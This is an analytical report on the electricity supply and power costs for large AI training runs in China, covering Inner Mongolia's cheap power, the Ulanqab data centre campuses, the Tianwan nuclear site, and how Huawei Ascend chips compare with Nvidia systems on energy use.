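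The same commentary warns that a training cluster can jump from 30% to 100% of its power in milliseconds, which makes voltage on a weak grid unstable. This is a real engineering problem, but batteries or capacitors at the site can smooth the jumps. The commentary exaggerates when it warns that a one-minute power cut can ruin a whole run. The run loses only the work done since the last saved copy of the weights, plus the time to restart.

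### Prices and subsidies in Inner Mongolia

Computing centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, all charges included, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Zhang Jianxue, a manager at China Mobile's cloud computing centre in Inner Mongolia. *Ulaanqab emerges as AI computing hub* (Zhang, 2026) gives 0.30 yuan for Ulanqab and 0.60 to 0.70 yuan for the east coast. Both sources have an interest in promoting the region, and they disagree about the coastal price, but both put the price of electricity in Inner Mongolia at half the coastal price or less.

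Tao notes that Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou also reportedly offer electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large centres that use domestic chips. With the full discount on the 0.33 yuan price, a centre would pay about 0.17 yuan, roughly a fifth of the price near Shanghai. It isn't clear whether the 0.33 yuan already includes some subsidy. The policy favours less efficient chips such as Ascends, because they use more electricity and the discount applies to all of it.

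The cold helps too. Ulanqab's average temperature is about 5°C, so its data centres need less power for cooling.

### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, about 350 km north-west of Beijing, is the best example of cheap power attracting AI chips. According to *远景科技乌兰察布超级算力枢纽投产，总规划电力容量2GW* (陆, 2026), the city had 165,000 petaflops of computing capacity running by mid-2026, up from 125,000 in 2025. If the 2026 figure is for 16-bit precision, it equals about 167,000 H100s, more than half of Inner Mongolia's official total. The city has signed contracts for 89 data centre projects.

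The largest campus there with a published estimate belongs to VNET, a Chinese data centre operator. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that its chips, probably Ascend 910Cs, are equivalent to 123,000 H100s and draw 221 megawatts. ByteDance may own and use them. At that size, the campus would be about 50% larger than Horinger, but the estimate is less certain because it does not draw on company disclosures, as Epoch AI's Horinger estimate partly does.

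Epoch AI projects that the VNET campus will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents and 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027. That would be enough for the reference run on one campus, even if the chips achieved only 30% of their peak speed. Filling the campus with 910Cs would take about 350,000 more chips, four-fifths of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The campus may therefore have power and finished halls before it has the chips. Satellite images show that the next building needed only its roof, and it will probably be running by the end of December.

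Envision's campus is still much smaller than its publicity suggests. The first phase opened on 6 August 2026 with 120 megawatts, which Envision has already allocated to two technology companies, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026). That is 6% of the planned 2 GW. At the VNET campus's efficiency, 120 megawatts would run about 67,000 H100-equivalents, but allocated power is weak evidence of how many chips the customers have installed.

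The finished campus is physically plausible. Envision (2026) says its million accelerators will deliver a million petaflops. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 supernodes would need about 1.9 GW to deliver that at 16-bit precision, which just fits within 2 GW. Envision says it gets more than 80% of its electricity directly from wind and solar (Global Times, *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab*, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, said Envision needs its own wind farms and dedicated lines to support a million-chip cluster. At the ratio of wind and solar capacity to load in the projects already running, a steady 2 GW load would take 6 to 9 GW of wind and solar, or 30% to 45% of Ulanqab's total renewable capacity at the end of 2025.

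DeepSeek wants at least part of its planned gigawatt campus in Ulanqab running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by ServerNews. In August, China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) quoted sources who said that DeepSeek and the city had held talks but had not committed to the project, and that the company was renting equipment from local providers on a limited scale. But DeepSeek had already advertised for a senior data centre maintenance engineer in Ulanqab, according to Global Times, and its reported order for 160,000 Ascend chips suggests it is serious about Inner Mongolia. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would draw about 170 megawatts, a sixth of the planned gigawatt.

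### Tianwan

*AI 2027* puts its central site at the Tianwan nuclear plant, on the coast of Jiangsu province. The real plant has six reactors with a total capacity of about 6.6 GW, a tenth of China's nuclear capacity, and its owner has been building two more of about 1.2 GW each. Reactors run at night and during windless weeks, so a data centre beside them would not need wind and solar farms with several times the capacity of its load.

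But Tianwan already supplies the grid in Jiangsu and the rest of eastern China, and since 2024 it has also piped steam to a nearby petrochemical complex. If its reactors run 90% of the time, they average about 5.9 GW, so the story's 2 GW site would take a third of the electricity. Jiangsu has almost no curtailed power to replace it. The province could burn more coal, since Jiangsu and the three other big eastern provinces have added about 60 GW of coal plants since 2022. The two new reactors would also produce enough for the site, but grid planners have presumably counted on them for other users.

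The story's 2 GW is also low for Chinese chips. It is 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.8 at the VNET campus and 2.1 at Horinger. If Ascends supplied all 2 million H100-equivalents, the site would need around 4 GW, more than 60% of the existing plant's capacity. The story's mixture includes many Nvidia chips, so the site would need between 2 and 4 GW.

China could power a site at Tianwan, but the site would take firm power from a region that uses nearly all it has, and it would pay coastal prices. Inner Mongolia makes more sense unless the planners care most about steady supply, or about having engineers and cities nearby. A new nuclear plant elsewhere would be slow to build, although China is good at building them. China had 36 reactors under construction in April and wants 110 GW of nuclear capacity by 2030, according to Wu in *Driven by AI demand, China on track to pass US*.

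### Trading power for chip quality

Huawei's Ascend chips use more electricity than recent Nvidia chips for the same arithmetic. Blablová and Rahman list Nvidia's B200 at 2.25 petaflops and 1,000 watts and Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.75 petaflops and 700 watts, so the B200 does about twice as much arithmetic per watt. But the chips account for only about half of a system's power, and the rest goes to processors, switches and optical modules, so it is better to compare whole systems.

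At 40% utilisation, the reference run needs about 290,000 petaflops of peak speed. A Blackwell NVL72 rack supplies 180 of them for 145 kilowatts, and a CloudMatrix 384 supplies 300 for 559:

290,000 / 180 × 145 kilowatts ≈ 233 megawatts on Blackwell

290,000 / 300 × 559 kilowatts ≈ 540 megawatts on Ascend

The Ascend result is close to the 520 megawatts implied by the VNET campus and somewhat below the 610 implied by Horinger, which also has older 910Bs. Cooling would add to both results. The costs below cover a full year of operation and use 0.78 yuan as the electricity price near Beijing or Shanghai.

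| | Blackwell NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems needed | about 1,610 | about 965 |
| Power | 233 megawatts | 540 megawatts |
| Electricity per year | 2.0 TWh | 4.7 TWh |
| Yearly cost in Inner Mongolia | 0.67 billion yuan | 1.56 billion yuan |
| Yearly cost near Beijing or Shanghai | 1.59 billion yuan | 3.68 billion yuan |

In Inner Mongolia, the Ascend site would cost 0.88 billion yuan (about $130 million) a year more to power than the Nvidia site. But it would cost almost the same as powering the Nvidia site near Shanghai, because Ascends use 2.3 times as much electricity and the coastal price is 2.4 times as high. With the full 50% subsidy, the Ascend site in Inner Mongolia would cost about half as much to power as the Nvidia site near Shanghai.

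This depends on Ascends reaching the same share of their peak speed as Nvidia chips. If they reached only 30%, the site would need a third more of them, draw 720 megawatts and cost about 2.1 billion yuan a year to power. Inner Mongolia's prices would then make up for most, but not all, of the difference between the chips.

None of these sums is large compared with the price of the hardware. If an Ascend site for the reference run cost as much per H100-equivalent as the VNET campus, estimated at $8.4 billion for 123,000 H100-equivalents, it would cost about $20 billion, or $4 billion a year over five years. Its electricity would cost about $230 million a year in Inner Mongolia and $540 million near Shanghai. According to the Yicai article on Ulanqab, electricity makes up about 80% of an AI data centre's running costs, which can be true only if running costs exclude the chips.

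### What cheap power cannot replace

China already has more power than it has chips to use it. The Institute for Progress expects about 2.4 million H100-equivalents to arrive in the country in 2027. If they were all Ascend systems, they would draw about 4.5 GW, less than a sixth of the coal capacity that China opened in the first half of 2026. Doubling the electricity supply would not increase the supply of chips, which depends on high-bandwidth memory, working processors and American export rules. Inner Mongolia's surplus power would be far more useful to a country with plenty of chips and too little electricity.

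Cheap power brings data centres closer together but doesn't connect them. The VNET campus and Horinger are both in Inner Mongolia, roughly 130 km apart, and Epoch AI thinks both mostly use Ascend 910Cs. Together they have about 204,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the reference run in about 142 days at 40% utilisation. A signal would take less than a millisecond to travel between them. The two owners would still have to agree to share their machines, and somebody would have to provide enough fibre between the sites.

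Low electricity prices have not persuaded the best labs to train on Ascends either. American officials believe that DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews. If they are right, DeepSeek risked using banned hardware in the region where power for Ascends is cheapest and subsidies for domestic chips are most generous. Saving a few hundred million yuan a year on electricity matters little to a lab if its training runs keep failing.
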